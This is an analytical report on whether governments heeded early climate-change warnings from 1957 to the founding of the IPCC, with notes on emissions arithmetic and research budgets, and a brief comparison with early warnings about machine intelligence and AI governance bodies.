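# Were the early climate warnings heeded? From 1957 to the IPCC, and the comparison with warnings about machine intelligence

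## The claim, and six levels of response to a warning

In 1957 scientists in the United States published papers on the carbon dioxide people were adding to the air and how it might affect the climate. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Apart from brief dips, carbon dioxide emissions rose throughout those years and have kept rising since. The claim to test is that governments responded to the early climate warnings by creating institutions but did too little to reduce emissions.

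A warning is a public statement that a course of action may cause serious harm, made so that others will act. A prediction without alarm is not a warning, so there is some doubt about whether scientists gave one in 1957. A scientist could have written out of curiosity as easily as out of fear that burning fuels was a "large scale geophysical experiment", a description from one of that year's papers quoted in Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's beginnings.

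People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare early warnings about climate change with early warnings about machine intelligence. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good published warnings about thinking machines in the 1960s. In the usual account, nobody listened to them, whereas governments heeded the climate scientists by creating a UN panel and agreeing to a treaty.

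Whether the climate warnings were heeded matters to anyone designing institutions for AI, because the IPCC is a popular model for them. If the warnings worked, a scientific panel followed by a treaty looks worth copying. If they did not, an institution modelled on the IPCC may describe the problem very well while the problem keeps growing. It is also possible that the panel did its job well but the job was too small, in which case the lesson is what else to build alongside such a panel.

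### Why carbon dioxide keeps rising when emissions slow down

Burning coal, oil and gas combines the carbon in them with oxygen to form carbon dioxide. The gas lets sunlight in but absorbs part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so air with more carbon dioxide holds more heat. About half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year stays in the air, according to Barrett (2026) in *Record greenhouse gases trap in more heat for the future*, a statement for the WMO. Seawater, plants and soils take up the rest. Over the past decade the ocean took up 29% of human emissions and the land 21%, according to *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025) from the Global Carbon Project, a research consortium that tracks carbon emissions and uptake worldwide.

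Emissions are a flow, measured in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2) per year. Concentration is a stock, the amount in the air at a given moment, measured in parts per million (ppm). Concentration can keep rising while emissions fall, just as the water in a bathtub keeps rising while someone slowly closes the tap, as long as more comes in than drains out.

One ppm corresponds to about 7.8 GtCO2, so for any year:

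change in concentration (ppm) = (emissions − uptake by land and ocean) ÷ 7.8

Emissions are now close to 42 GtCO2 a year. If land and ocean absorb 21 of that, the atmospheric concentration rises by 2.7 ppm, and it keeps rising by about that much each year if emissions stay at 42. If emissions fall by a third, to 28, the concentration still rises by 0.9 ppm a year. It holds steady only if they fall to 21, half of today's level, and probably not for long, since land and ocean absorb as much as they do partly because the concentration keeps rising.

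The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the growth of total emissions, which add land-use change such as deforestation to fuels and cement, at 0.3% a year over the past decade, against 1.7% a year in the decade before. Despite this large slowdown, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from 377.5 ppm in 2004 to 426.8 ppm in 2025, on Barrett's figures, and it is still climbing. Someone who says the curve is bending, meaning the yearly flow of emissions, can therefore be right in the same year as someone who points to the growing stock of carbon dioxide in the air.

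A stock also makes delay more harmful, because part of every year's emissions stays in the air for centuries. A cut that begins in 1990 therefore leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than an equal cut that begins in 2020. This is why both the length of the thirty-one-year period and its starting date matter.

### The panel and the treaty

The IPCC is an assessment body, which means it reviews and summarises research for governments but makes no rules. It may set out the risks and the options for dealing with them, but under the principles in IPCC (1998) its reports are to stay neutral on policy, so it may not tell a government which option to take.

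The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty under which governments still meet every year to negotiate. Its members may agree on aims, report their emissions and write further treaties, but the convention itself does not limit any country's emissions and cannot impose a limit without that country's consent.

The IPCC is an intergovernmental panel. Its members are states, as Skodvin explains, and the states nominate the scientists who take part. According to AIP's *International Cooperation* (2026), part of a history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics, a report can come out only when every participating government accepts the wording. AIP considers that rule likely to cause paralysis, but says it worked because nearly all the delegates were scientists and expected objections to come with reasons. Under the panel's written principles, which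 are a little looser, participants should make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, record the differing views. On either account, governments cannot easily dismiss an IPCC report as the opinion of outsiders. The panel describes its work in IPCC (2010) as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

Article 2 of the convention, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, makes the ultimate objective the "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations" at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. This aim concerns the stock of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, so by the arithmetic above, neither slower growth in emissions nor a modest fall can achieve it. The convention's means were much weaker than its aim. It calls on industrialised countries only to adopt policies on emissions and to report periodically, according to the UNFCCC's guide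 to its own process. Binding emissions targets came only with a second treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

### Six things that can follow a warning

People use "heeded" for several quite different responses. Six are worth keeping apart.

1. *Attention.* People with power or an audience take notice. In September 1988 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the Royal Society that global warming was a key issue, as AIP recounts.
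2. *Funded research.* Someone pays to find out more. The Global Atmospheric Research Program began in 1967, mainly to improve weather forecasts, but its organisers had seen carbon dioxide rising and meant to study climate too.
3. *Official assessment.* Governments commission a review of the evidence and accept its findings. The IPCC has produced six full assessment reports.
4. *Stated commitment.* Governments declare an aim or make a promise. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they undertook to keep warming well below 2°C.
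5. *Measures that cost or bind someone.* A law, a tax or a treaty obliges somebody to pay or to stop. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 36 industrialised countries and the European Union, which averaged a 5% cut from 1990 levels over 2008–2012.
6. *A change in the outcome.* The harm, or its cause, ends up smaller than it would otherwise have been. The Global Carbon Project lists 35 countries whose emissions declined over 2015–2024 while their economies grew, though a decline alone does not show what caused it.

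Scholars have drawn similar ladders before. The political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky described stages through which research passes on its way into policy, and Landry's *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* used evidence from social science to compare each stage with the one below it. It found that the main barrier was at the very bottom, in getting research passed on at all. Climate research got over that barrier long ago, and its difficulties are near the top. Landry's ladder also stops at application, whereas the sixth level here is about whether outcomes in the world changed.

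An action can count as a response at one of these levels without being prompted by the warning. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 paid for the work in which a young scientist showed that carbon dioxide was rising, but the research programme's government sponsors had the Cold War in mind, and climate change was a low priority. According to AIP, the discovery might otherwise have come a decade or more later. So a second-level response can come before any alarm. It can also be partly for show. Thatcher increased the budget for climate research, but most of the money was relabelled or taken from other programmes.

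The same problem arises at the sixth level. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, although the projected range includes a small rise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to the oil shock that followed the conflict with Iran. Even if emissions do fall, a drop caused by the closure of a shipping strait is not evidence that anyone heeded climate scientists. Showing that a warning changed the outcome requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the warning, institution or policy under study.

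Governments reached the highest level of response to a different environmental warning, about the ozone layer. In 1985 twenty nations signed a convention on the ozone layer that AIP calls toothless. Two years later, after the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments pledged in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the chemicals responsible, and emissions of those chemicals fell steeply over the following decade. The chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol held back global warming too, although its main purpose was to protect people and ecosystems from the loss of ozone.

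### Which level people mean by "heeded"

In the summer of 1988 some 300 people, most of them scientific experts, met in Toronto and called on the world to cut its emissions to about 20% below the 1988 level by 2005. The meeting drew wide publicity, and top politicians began to pay attention. Governments founded the IPCC the same year. By 2005 emissions had risen by more than a third. Governments therefore heeded the scientists of 1988 at the first and third levels, but not at the sixth, measured against the scientists' own target. AIP judges the IPCC a remarkable success at giving advice, "whether or not governments paid heed". That is a fair verdict on an assessment body, but it doesn't settle whether governments responded at the higher levels.

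The Paris Agreement divides in a similar way. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the UN Environment Programme's latest calculations. If countries do everything they have promised, the world will be 2.6°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. On its current path it will be 2.8°C warmer. Keeping the promises would therefore prevent about 0.2°C of warming but still leave the world 0.6°C above the 2°C mark. Most of the shortfall belongs to the fourth level, because governments agreed on an aim and then pledged much less than it requires. Governments can also withdraw their commitments. *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and is due to leave the convention itself in 2027.

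Two people can accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether governments heeded the climate warnings, if one is thinking of the panel and the treaties and the other of the carbon dioxide in the air. The Global Carbon Project expects carbon dioxide to reach 427.7 ppm in 2026, 54% above its pre-industrial level. Most disagreement about the climate case is of this kind and goes away once both people say which level of response they mean. The disagreement that remains is about what would have happened without the warnings. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise bring, but it is hard to say how much of that growth resulted from the warnings.

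The contrast with AI has the same weakness. People tend to credit the climate response with its panel and treaties, then fault the AI response for lacking binding rules or safer machines. A fair comparison is between responses at the same level, the same number of years after each warning.

The report begins with the starting date, because every count of years depends on it and 1957 is only one candidate. It then covers what governments did up to 1988, level by level, and the emissions record with its counterfactual, which is the test of the sixth level. The reasons climate institutions fell short come next, because they depend on how far short the institutions fell. After that come a comparison of the warnings about thinking machines with the climate warnings at the same age, and an account of the bodies governments have built for AI since 2023 and their power to bind anyone. What the climate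 record implies for AI depends on all of these answers, so it comes near the end, followed by the verdict on the claim.

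## When the warning was given: 1957 and the other possible dates

The count of thirty-one years starts from a paper that Roger Revelle and Hans Suess published in the journal *Tellus* in 1957. Revelle directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and had hired Suess, a chemist, to work on radioactive carbon. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (American Institute of Physics, 2021) that many people now regard their paper as the start of the global warming debates. Yet Revelle and Suess spent most of the paper arguing that the oceans were absorbing the added carbon dioxide.

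### What Revelle and Suess found

In the mid-1950s few scientists worried about carbon dioxide from fuel, because they expected the sea, which holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air, to absorb it. Revelle and Suess studied the question using carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years. Coal and oil are too old to have any left, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and the dilution shows up in tree rings.

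Revelle and Suess estimated from such measurements that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea. Two other teams published similar results at the same time, and all three estimated that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years, which seemed fast enough to carry the extra gas into the depths. Revelle and Suess therefore wrote that most of the carbon dioxide from fuels "must have been absorbed by the oceans", a passage Weart quotes in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*.

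The ten-year figure, however, describes only the exchange of carbon dioxide between air and sea, which leaves the amount in the air unchanged if one molecule leaves the water for each one that enters. How much the sea removes depends on how much extra carbon the water can hold. Revelle worked that out only in early 1956, from a puzzle about seawater chemistry that had bothered him since he led a scientific survey of Bikini atoll before the nuclear tests of 1946. When seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, a chain of reactions among the dissolved ions pushes some of the gas back out. Revelle calculated that the carbon dioxide in the air has to rise by about 10% for the carbon in the water to rise by 1%.

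Suppose the air and the surface water each hold 100 units of carbon. If the two rose in step, new gas would split evenly between them. On Revelle's figures, by the time the water has gained 1 unit the air has gained 10, so the water takes one eleventh of the new gas, or 9%. More generally, if W is the carbon in the water that the gas can reach and A is the carbon in the air:

share of new gas entering the water = W ÷ (W + 10 × A)

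The whole ocean (W) holds about 50 times as much carbon as the air (A), so its share of the added gas comes to 50/60, or five sixths. It would reach that share only after all the deep water had met the air, which takes at least centuries. Over a few years, only the top layer matters. The top 2% of the ocean holds roughly as much carbon as the air, which brings the share down to one eleventh. The ocean's actual share today, 29%, lies in between because currents keep carrying surface water down and bringing up water that has not yet absorbed its part.

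Revelle put the result in one short technical paragraph. In his archive, that paragraph is on a different kind of paper from the rest of the August 1956 draft and is attached with Scotch tape. Weart thinks it virtually contradicts the main point of the text around it. Revelle had privately told collaborators that 80% of the carbon dioxide added to the air would stay there, but anyone who read the published paper quickly would have thought that the ocean would absorb most of it.

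The paper's forecast was also mild. Revelle assumed that industry would keep emitting at the 1950s rate, so the carbon dioxide concentration would level off after a few centuries, having risen by 40% or less. Before sending the paper off, he added a remark. The abstract of *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (Revelle and Suess, 1957) states that the increase is small at present but may become significant in future decades if fuel burning continues to rise exponentially.

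Revelle had already given Congress a much steeper estimate. In February 1956, he told a House committee that by 2010 people would have added about 1,700 billion tons of carbon dioxide, some 70% of what the air then held, according to the transcript in All Our Yesterdays' *Roger Revelle sexes up the dossier to House Committee on Appropriations* (2025), a post on a climate history website. Constant emissions could not have produced that figure. At 9 billion tons a year, the rate for 1950 in TIME's *One Big Greenhouse* (1956), another 54 years of burning would add about 490 billion tons. The physicist Gilbert Plass estimated that everything burned up to 1959 had produced about 360 billion tons. Together these amount to half of what Revelle told the committee, so he must have assumed rapid growth in emissions, unlike in the curve in his draft.

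### Whether it was a warning

The paper meets neither half of the definition of a warning, since it describes no serious harm and calls on nobody to prevent any. Revelle wrote of a "large scale geophysical experiment" and added only that it could not have happened in the past or be repeated in the future. Weart argues in the American Institute of Physics essay that Revelle was not warning anyone, because most scientists of the time considered "experiment" a benign word and the passage pointed to a fascinating chance to study the planet. He also reports another historian's judgement that "this famous paper was basically a grant proposal". The abstract ends by noting that the International Geophysical Year offered an opportunity to collect the missing data.

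TIME took a similar view of Revelle in May 1956. It explained how warming might feed on itself until the icecaps of Antarctica and Greenland melted and flooded the coasts. It then said that Revelle "has not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe" and that he and his colleagues intended to keep watching.

Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues read Revelle differently in *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*. They write that he did not expect the results of the experiment to be good, citing the same TIME article, which reported his view that carbon dioxide might have "a violent effect" on the climate. The article is weak evidence for that claim, given its later remarks about warning. They also say the 1957 paper found that about half the gas had gone into the oceans, but Revelle and Suess wrote "most". What Revelle told politicians is better evidence for their reading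 of him.

Some of that was neutral or even cheerful. At the February 1956 hearing Revelle said that "nobody knows what this will do", and gave the example of an Arctic Ocean open to shipping, with people living along its coasts. In March he spoke to senators. All Our Yesterdays' *scientist explains climate change to US senators* (2023) lists the coverage that followed. The Los Angeles Times ran "Gas fumes suspected as factor in climate" on page 25, and the Washington Post ran "Fumes seen warming arctic seas" on page 3.

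By the next year, Revelle's tone had darkened. *In 1957, Climate Scientist Warned Congress* (Johnson, 2020) transcribes his testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 May 1957. He said that carbon dioxide could easily rise by about 20%, that belts of rainfall would move north, and that southern California and a good part of Texas would become "real deserts". He also spoke of past shifts in climate that had brought down civilisations. He then qualified all of this by adding that only God knew whether what he was saying was true.

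This testimony meets the first half of the definition, because a respected scientist described serious harm, in public, to people with power. The second half is harder to apply, because the hearing was about money for the Geophysical Year, and Revelle wanted measurements from Congress. The programme helped pay for the work of Charles Keeling, the young geochemist Revelle hired, who had detected the rise in carbon dioxide by 1960. If Revelle's testimony was a warning, Congress did roughly what he asked within about three years. Treating the next thirty-one years as a refusal to listen would blame politicians for not doing something he had not asked them to do.

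In May 1966, a year after helping to write a report for the president on rising carbon dioxide, Revelle told readers of the Saturday Review that their attitude to the rise "should probably contain more curiosity than apprehension". In the same passage, however, he cautioned that even a small warming might shift the belts of low rainfall.

### Other voices in 1957

Newspapers were sometimes blunter than the scientists. In June 1957 the Canberra Times ran an agency report, reprinted in HotWhopper's *Industry May Be Warming Earth* (2013), on American plans to sample Antarctic air during the Geophysical Year. Officials said that people were pouring out carbon dioxide and that no one there knew how much of it stayed in the air. In November the Birmingham Post ran a piece headlined "Our Coal Fires are Melting the Poles", as All Our Yesterdays' *Our Coal Fires are melting the poles* (2024) records.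 Four days later the Hammond Times in Indiana said that waste gases might cause "a large scale global warming, with radical climate changes", and added, "It's a serious problem, friends." Shapiro (2007) found that article while looking for early uses of "global warming" for *Further Antedating of "Global Warming"*.

The clearest warning of 1957 came in December, when Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, told the American Chemical Society that rising carbon dioxide might someday melt the polar icecaps and flood the world's coasts. According to All Our Yesterdays' *Mystery of the Warming World* (2024), this speech and Revelle's testimony prompted a long article on page 26 of a Washington newspaper in January 1958.

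Teller was also campaigning for hundreds of nuclear power plants. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of nuclear research, had an interest in promoting nuclear power too. A few years later, in an after-dinner talk at a science fair in Tennessee that Oreskes and her co-authors describe, Weinberg counted the build-up of carbon dioxide among the problems "on whose solution the entire future of the human race depends". This interest gave listeners a reason to discount both men, though it does not make either of them wrong about carbon dioxide.

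The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026) reports that most items about carbon dioxide appeared in the back pages, so collecting these reports today can make the public of the time seem better informed than it was. One popular account from 1957 argued for producing as much of the gas as possible, on the grounds that it was helping to make the world warmer and drier. In 1956 two respected scientists, Maurice Ewing and William Donn, had proposed that an ice-free Arctic Ocean would set off an ice age. This was the best-publicised theory of climate catastrophe in those years, so an official in 1957 who wanted to heed climate scientists could reasonably have prepared for a colder climate.

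### How hindsight changed the paper

Scientists who used the 1957 paper soon after it appeared took it as reassuring. Bolin and Bischof (1970), reviewing measurements of carbon dioxide, cited Revelle and Suess for the opinion that the ocean had absorbed most of the gas, and then cited later work against them. Modern summaries often say the opposite. A short entry in Science News, for example, credits Revelle and Suess with reporting that the oceans take up less carbon dioxide than people had thought. The taped paragraph turned out to be right, and people now remember it instead of the rest of the paper.

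Much the same happened to the sentence about the experiment, which a Weather Underground article introduces with the word "warned". Even the Saturday Review piece in which Revelle recommended curiosity now appears in an All Our Yesterdays post titled *scientist warns public about carbon dioxide build-up*, although the post acknowledges that he was not yet telling people to watch out.

A striking sentence is easy to quote, and readers who know what happened next read alarm into it. Bolin and Eriksson explained the chemistry properly two years later, but their paper has no such sentence, and few people outside the field have heard of it. Hindsight will also distort any history that picks out early warnings by looking for sentences that came true, because it leaves out equally confident predictions that did not come true.

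### The other starting dates

The earliest possible date is 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. He was studying the ice ages, and thought that such a rise would take about three thousand years at the rate people then burned coal. His colleague Arvid Högbom estimated that the sea would absorb five sixths of the gas. By 1908 coal burning had grown enough for Arrhenius to speak of centuries, but he looked forward to the warming, hoping for "more equable and better climates" and heavier crops, so 1896 is too early a date for the warning.

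Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer, has a stronger claim. In 1938 he argued that carbon dioxide had already risen by about 10% and that this could explain a warming then under way. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, treat his paper as the first to assert that human activity could change the Earth's climate, and they consider him ahead of Revelle and Suess on the slowness of the ocean. But Callendar also assumed constant emissions, and he thought that a little warming would do no harm and would hold off the return of the "deadly glaciers".

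The experts who dismissed both men had reasonable grounds. A laboratory test in 1900 seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air blocked all the heat it could, so adding more would make no difference, and water vapour appeared to block the same wavelengths. The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) explains that the test was misleading because heat escapes to space from the thin, dry upper air, where more gas matters even if the air below is saturated. Arrhenius made much of this argument in 1901, but hardly anyone noticed, and Plass settled the point only in the 1950s, with better measurements and a digital computer. The ninety-two years counted from 1896 therefore include half a century in which a government that asked its best scientists would have heard that the idea was wrong.

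Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, working in Stockholm, have the best claim if the warning is dated to when the science became clear. In 1959 they explained the seawater mechanism clearly, used a model in which only the top 2% of the ocean mixes quickly with the air, and assumed that industry would grow exponentially. They also showed that the carbon-14 in wood could be explained without the ocean having absorbed most of the carbon dioxide. Bolin took the results to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington that spring. Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959* gives the forecast as a 25% increase over the 150 years ending in 2000. That wording implies a nineteenth-century baseline, and measured from there the forecast was close, if anything slightly low. Weart seems to count the same 25% from the 1950s, in which case it was reached in 2010. On either reading, the forecast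 was a far better guide than a levelling-off after several centuries, but it was a forecast with little sign of alarm.

In 1963 a conference held by the Conservation Foundation, a private American body, led to a report that warned of "potentially dangerous" increases in carbon dioxide. An official warning followed in 1965, when a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee called the matter a serious national concern. The last two candidate dates are 1979, when a report by a National Academy of Sciences group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, and 1985, when scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, urged governments to start considering policies.

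The end date is also open to choice, depending on the level of response. It is 1988 for official assessment and 1992 for stated commitment. For binding measures, it is 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, or more strictly 2005, when it came into force.

| Starting point | What it contained by way of alarm | Years to 1988 | Years to 1992 | Years to 1997 | Years to 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
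| Arrhenius, 1896 | None; he welcomed warming | 92 | 96 | 101 | 109 |
| Callendar, 1938 | None; he welcomed warming | 50 | 54 | 59 | 67 |
| Revelle and Suess, 1957 | None in the paper; deserts in Revelle's testimony | 31 | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| Bolin and Eriksson, 1959 | Little; a clear forecast | 29 | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Conservation Foundation, 1963 | "Potentially dangerous" increases | 25 | 29 | 34 | 42 |
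| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1965 | A serious national concern | 23 | 27 | 32 | 40 |
| Charney report, 1979 | About 3°C of warming from a doubling | 9 | 13 | 18 | 26 |
| Villach conference, 1985 | A call for governments to consider policies | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

The response took anywhere from 3 years to 109, depending on which dates a writer chooses for the warning and the response. Governments look quick if the warning is dated to Villach, but that ignores what the president's own advisers had written twenty years earlier. Dating it to Arrhenius makes governments look hopelessly slow, even though he welcomed the prospect of warming.

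Revelle's testimony in May 1957 and Teller's speech that December justify 1957 as a starting year better than the evidence usually cited. Both men publicly warned of serious harm, Revelle to legislators, but they spoke before Keeling had shown that carbon dioxide was accumulating, and neither could say how likely the harm was. By 1965 Keeling had several years of measurements, Bolin and Eriksson had explained why the sea would not absorb carbon dioxide as fast as it was emitted, and a government's own scientists had stated their concern. 1965 is therefore the better date for judging officials, and twenty-three years is a fairer measure of how long they took to set up the IPCC. Thirty-one years, counted from 1957, is about the longest delay the evidence supports.

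### Whether thirty-one years is long

Other hazards give some idea of what is normal. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, dates the first warnings about radiation to 1896 and about asbestos to 1898.

Experimenters began to report burns and sore eyes in 1896, only months after X-rays were discovered. An international committee on protection against X-rays and radium followed thirty-two years later, in 1928, and it could only make recommendations. The delay is very close to the climate figure, and the climate body had a similar lack of power, although the radiologists' committee could at least tell people what precautions to take. In 1898 British factory inspectors, among them Lucy Deane, reported on the harm asbestos dust did to workers. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced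 dust controls in 1931, thirty-three years after the inspectors' report, and banned asbestos altogether in 1999, a hundred and one years after it.

Thirty-one years is ordinary by that standard, but the responses differed in strength. Britain had a binding rule on asbestos after thirty-three years, though it covered only some workplaces and inspectors enforced it poorly. Thirty-one years after 1957, governments had set up the IPCC but had no binding climate targets. Those came in 2005, forty years later even when counted from 1965. The Agency also chose its cases largely because the lessons came late, so matching them is a low standard. Governments have sometimes moved much faster. They agreed a binding treaty to protect the ozone layer thirteen years after chemists gave their warning in 1974.

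The early warnings also differed in how visible the harm was. Deane and her colleagues could visit a factory and look at the dust and the workers, and the X-ray experimenters had burns on their own hands. In 1957 nobody could point to anyone carbon dioxide had injured, and the predicted damage was decades away. This partly explains why politicians were slow to act on carbon dioxide. It also meant that much of the gas responsible would already be in the air by the time the damage was obvious.

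## What governments did between 1957 and 1988

Governments paid for research on carbon dioxide and climate before most of their citizens had heard of the problem, then asked experts to assess it, but did not give it sustained public attention until the summer of 1988. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which dominated climate research until the late 1970s and did more than any other country to decide what kind of body the IPCC would be.

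### Attention

The White House heard of the problem early. On 8 February 1965 Lyndon Johnson became the first US president to mention it, telling Congress that the present generation had altered the atmosphere worldwide through radioactive materials and "a steady increase in carbon dioxide". Most of his message concerned visible pollution, such as roadside car dumps and strip mines, according to Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015). In 1969 one of President Nixon's top advisers wrote a memo about the sea rising ten feet by the next century. "Goodbye New York," it said, and it suggested that the administration ought to get involved, according to *Government* (2026), the American Institute of Physics' history of climate science as seen from Washington.

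The public heard a more confusing account. In 1961 a Weather Bureau expert announced that the world had been cooling since about 1940. For most of the next two decades, according to the American Institute of Physics, a magazine might print predictions of drowned cities one year and giant glaciers the next. Even environmentalists took little interest. In 1976 the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, asked its local branches about their concerns, and they gave climate change low priority if they mentioned it at all.

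Pollsters began asking about the greenhouse effect in the early 1980s. In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025). After a pollster described the problem, nearly two thirds called it somewhat or very serious. Most would never have raised it themselves, and only a small fraction knew that fossil fuels were the main cause. In another survey, Canadians were split about equally between blaming industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration.

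Press interest rose in the early 1980s and was falling by 1984. In November 1987 James Hansen, a climate scientist at the US space agency NASA, told a congressional committee that warming would become apparent within a decade or so, but reporters gave him little attention. Hansen told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that the hearing might have drawn more attention in hot weather, so they held the next one in summer. On 23 June 1988, with Washington at a record temperature and much of the country in drought, Hansen said he was 99% confident that a long-term warming trend was under way. American newspapers carried ten times as many articles on global warming that year as in 1987. By September, 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect.

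Public awareness rose much less than coverage did. Roughly half of Americans already knew of the problem when the summer began, and the articles brought the news to about another tenth. The summer probably had more effect on politicians, who introduced some 32 climate bills in Congress. It also tied the issue to a heat wave, which worried Stephen Schneider, another climate scientist who testified that year. Scientists had never claimed that one hot spell proved anything, but he feared people would dismiss the whole subject when the next cold, wet season came.

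### Research

By 1988 governments had been paying for climate research for thirty years, though often without meaning to. Scientists organised the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 partly to win about a billion dollars more for research on the Earth, and the American committee set aside some of its share to measure carbon dioxide. By 1973 seven satellites were supplying data to the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, set up in 1967, and to the related World Weather Watch. In 1974, 20 countries sent 40 ships to the tropical Atlantic to study how heat and moisture rise from the sea. Such data also helped people build computer models of the climate. Yet in 1975 scientists worldwide published only about 75 papers on any aspect of climate change, AIP reports.

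The American Institute of Physics gives some American budget figures, which show how small the effort was.

| Period | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | All federal meteorological research | About $50 million a year, a few percent of it for climate change |
| 1974 | Federal climate research | Under $20 million |
| 1977 | Department of Energy research on carbon dioxide | $1.5 million |
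| 1977 | The same, as the department's officials proposed it | Up to $30 million a year |
| From 1978 | National Climate Program Office | A few million dollars |
| 1980s | Research directly on global warming, by one estimate | Under $50 million a year |

These figures cover different things, so they show only the rough scale. Prices also more than tripled between 1965 and 1985, so $50 million in the 1980s bought about as much as $15 million had twenty years earlier. Even so, spending on climate change grew to several times the one or two million dollars a year of the mid-1960s.

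Much of this money had little to do with fear of warming. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a climate modelling project at the Rand Corporation, a research institute in California. After the project lost its civilian funding in 1970, a Pentagon research agency took it over. The agency needed users for an expensive new computer and wanted to know whether Soviet engineers might change the climate, deliberately or by accident. It classified the work as secret and code-named it Nile Blue.

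Fear of cooling also brought in money for research. In the early 1970s, several scientists who thought the present warm period might be ending wrote to President Nixon to recommend more research. Their letter helped start the planning that led to the National Climate Program Act of 1978. Droughts and high food prices kept the planning going, and in May 1976 a congressional committee held the first hearings with climate change as their main subject.

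The act disappointed the scientists. Members of Congress wanted services of immediate use to states and localities, and the new office had a weak mandate and no control over other agencies' budgets. The Department of Energy fared better, although some of its funding increase was money transferred from other programmes. By 1979 it had a dedicated carbon dioxide programme, which published the proceedings of a meeting in Miami Beach as Elliott and Machta's *Workshop on the Global Effects of Carbon Dioxide from Fossil Fuels* (1979).

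The growth stopped in 1980, when Congress was trying to balance the budget. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office the next year, planned to cut carbon dioxide research in particular. After the New York Times put one of Hansen's studies on its front page in 1981, the Department of Energy withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Al Gore, then a young congressman who had heard Revelle lecture at Harvard, helped organise hearings that embarrassed the administration into dropping the worst of the cuts.

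### What Johnson's advisers proposed in 1965

The government's scientists gave their first warning in November 1965, in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a broad report on pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Revelle chaired the group of five who wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide, and Keeling was a member. By then, measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole had shown that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 1.36% between 1958 and 1963, an increase equal to about half of what people had emitted by burning fuel.

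To forecast the year 2000, the group first estimated how much carbon dioxide people would have produced from fuel by then, as a share of the amount in the air in 1950. The total would be 28% if fuel use stayed at its 1959 level, 42% if it grew by 3.2% a year (the average for the past century), and close to 60% if it grew by 5% a year (the most recent rate). Assuming that half of the gas would stay in the air, as it had since 1958, they expected the concentration to rise by between 14% and 30%. For the rest of their calculations they used a rise of 25% from the nineteenth-century level, based on a United Nations projection of energy demand. The concentration in 2000 was about 32% above its pre-industrial level, so the forecast was good, if a little low.

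They were much less sure about the climate. They used another scientist's calculations to estimate that a 25% increase in carbon dioxide could warm the air near the ground by between 0.6°C and 4°C, depending on how much extra water vapour the warmer air would hold, but they thought the method probably exaggerated the warming. Newspapers in the 1950s had warned that the Antarctic ice cap might melt, but the group estimated that this would take 400 years even if a large share of the extra heat went into melting it. The group concluded that nobody could yet predict the effects in numbers, but that they "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings".

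In its conclusions, the group called for more measurements, but not for burning less fuel. It also called for a thorough study of ways to change the climate in the opposite direction, especially by making the Earth reflect more sunlight. For example, ships or aircraft might spread small floating particles over the tropical oceans. The group estimated that particles for one square mile would cost about $100, and that $500 million a year might change the Earth's reflectivity by 1%. Considering the importance of climate, the group wrote, "costs of this magnitude do not seem excessive".

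At $100 a square mile, $500 million would cover five million square miles of ocean, an area larger than the United States. That sum was also about ten times what the federal government was spending on all meteorological research. The scientists were therefore willing to consider a very expensive response. They apparently took the growth in fuel use as given and looked for a way to live with it. This was consistent with the view of leading experts at the time that technology could offset warming fairly cheaply if it ever became a nuisance.

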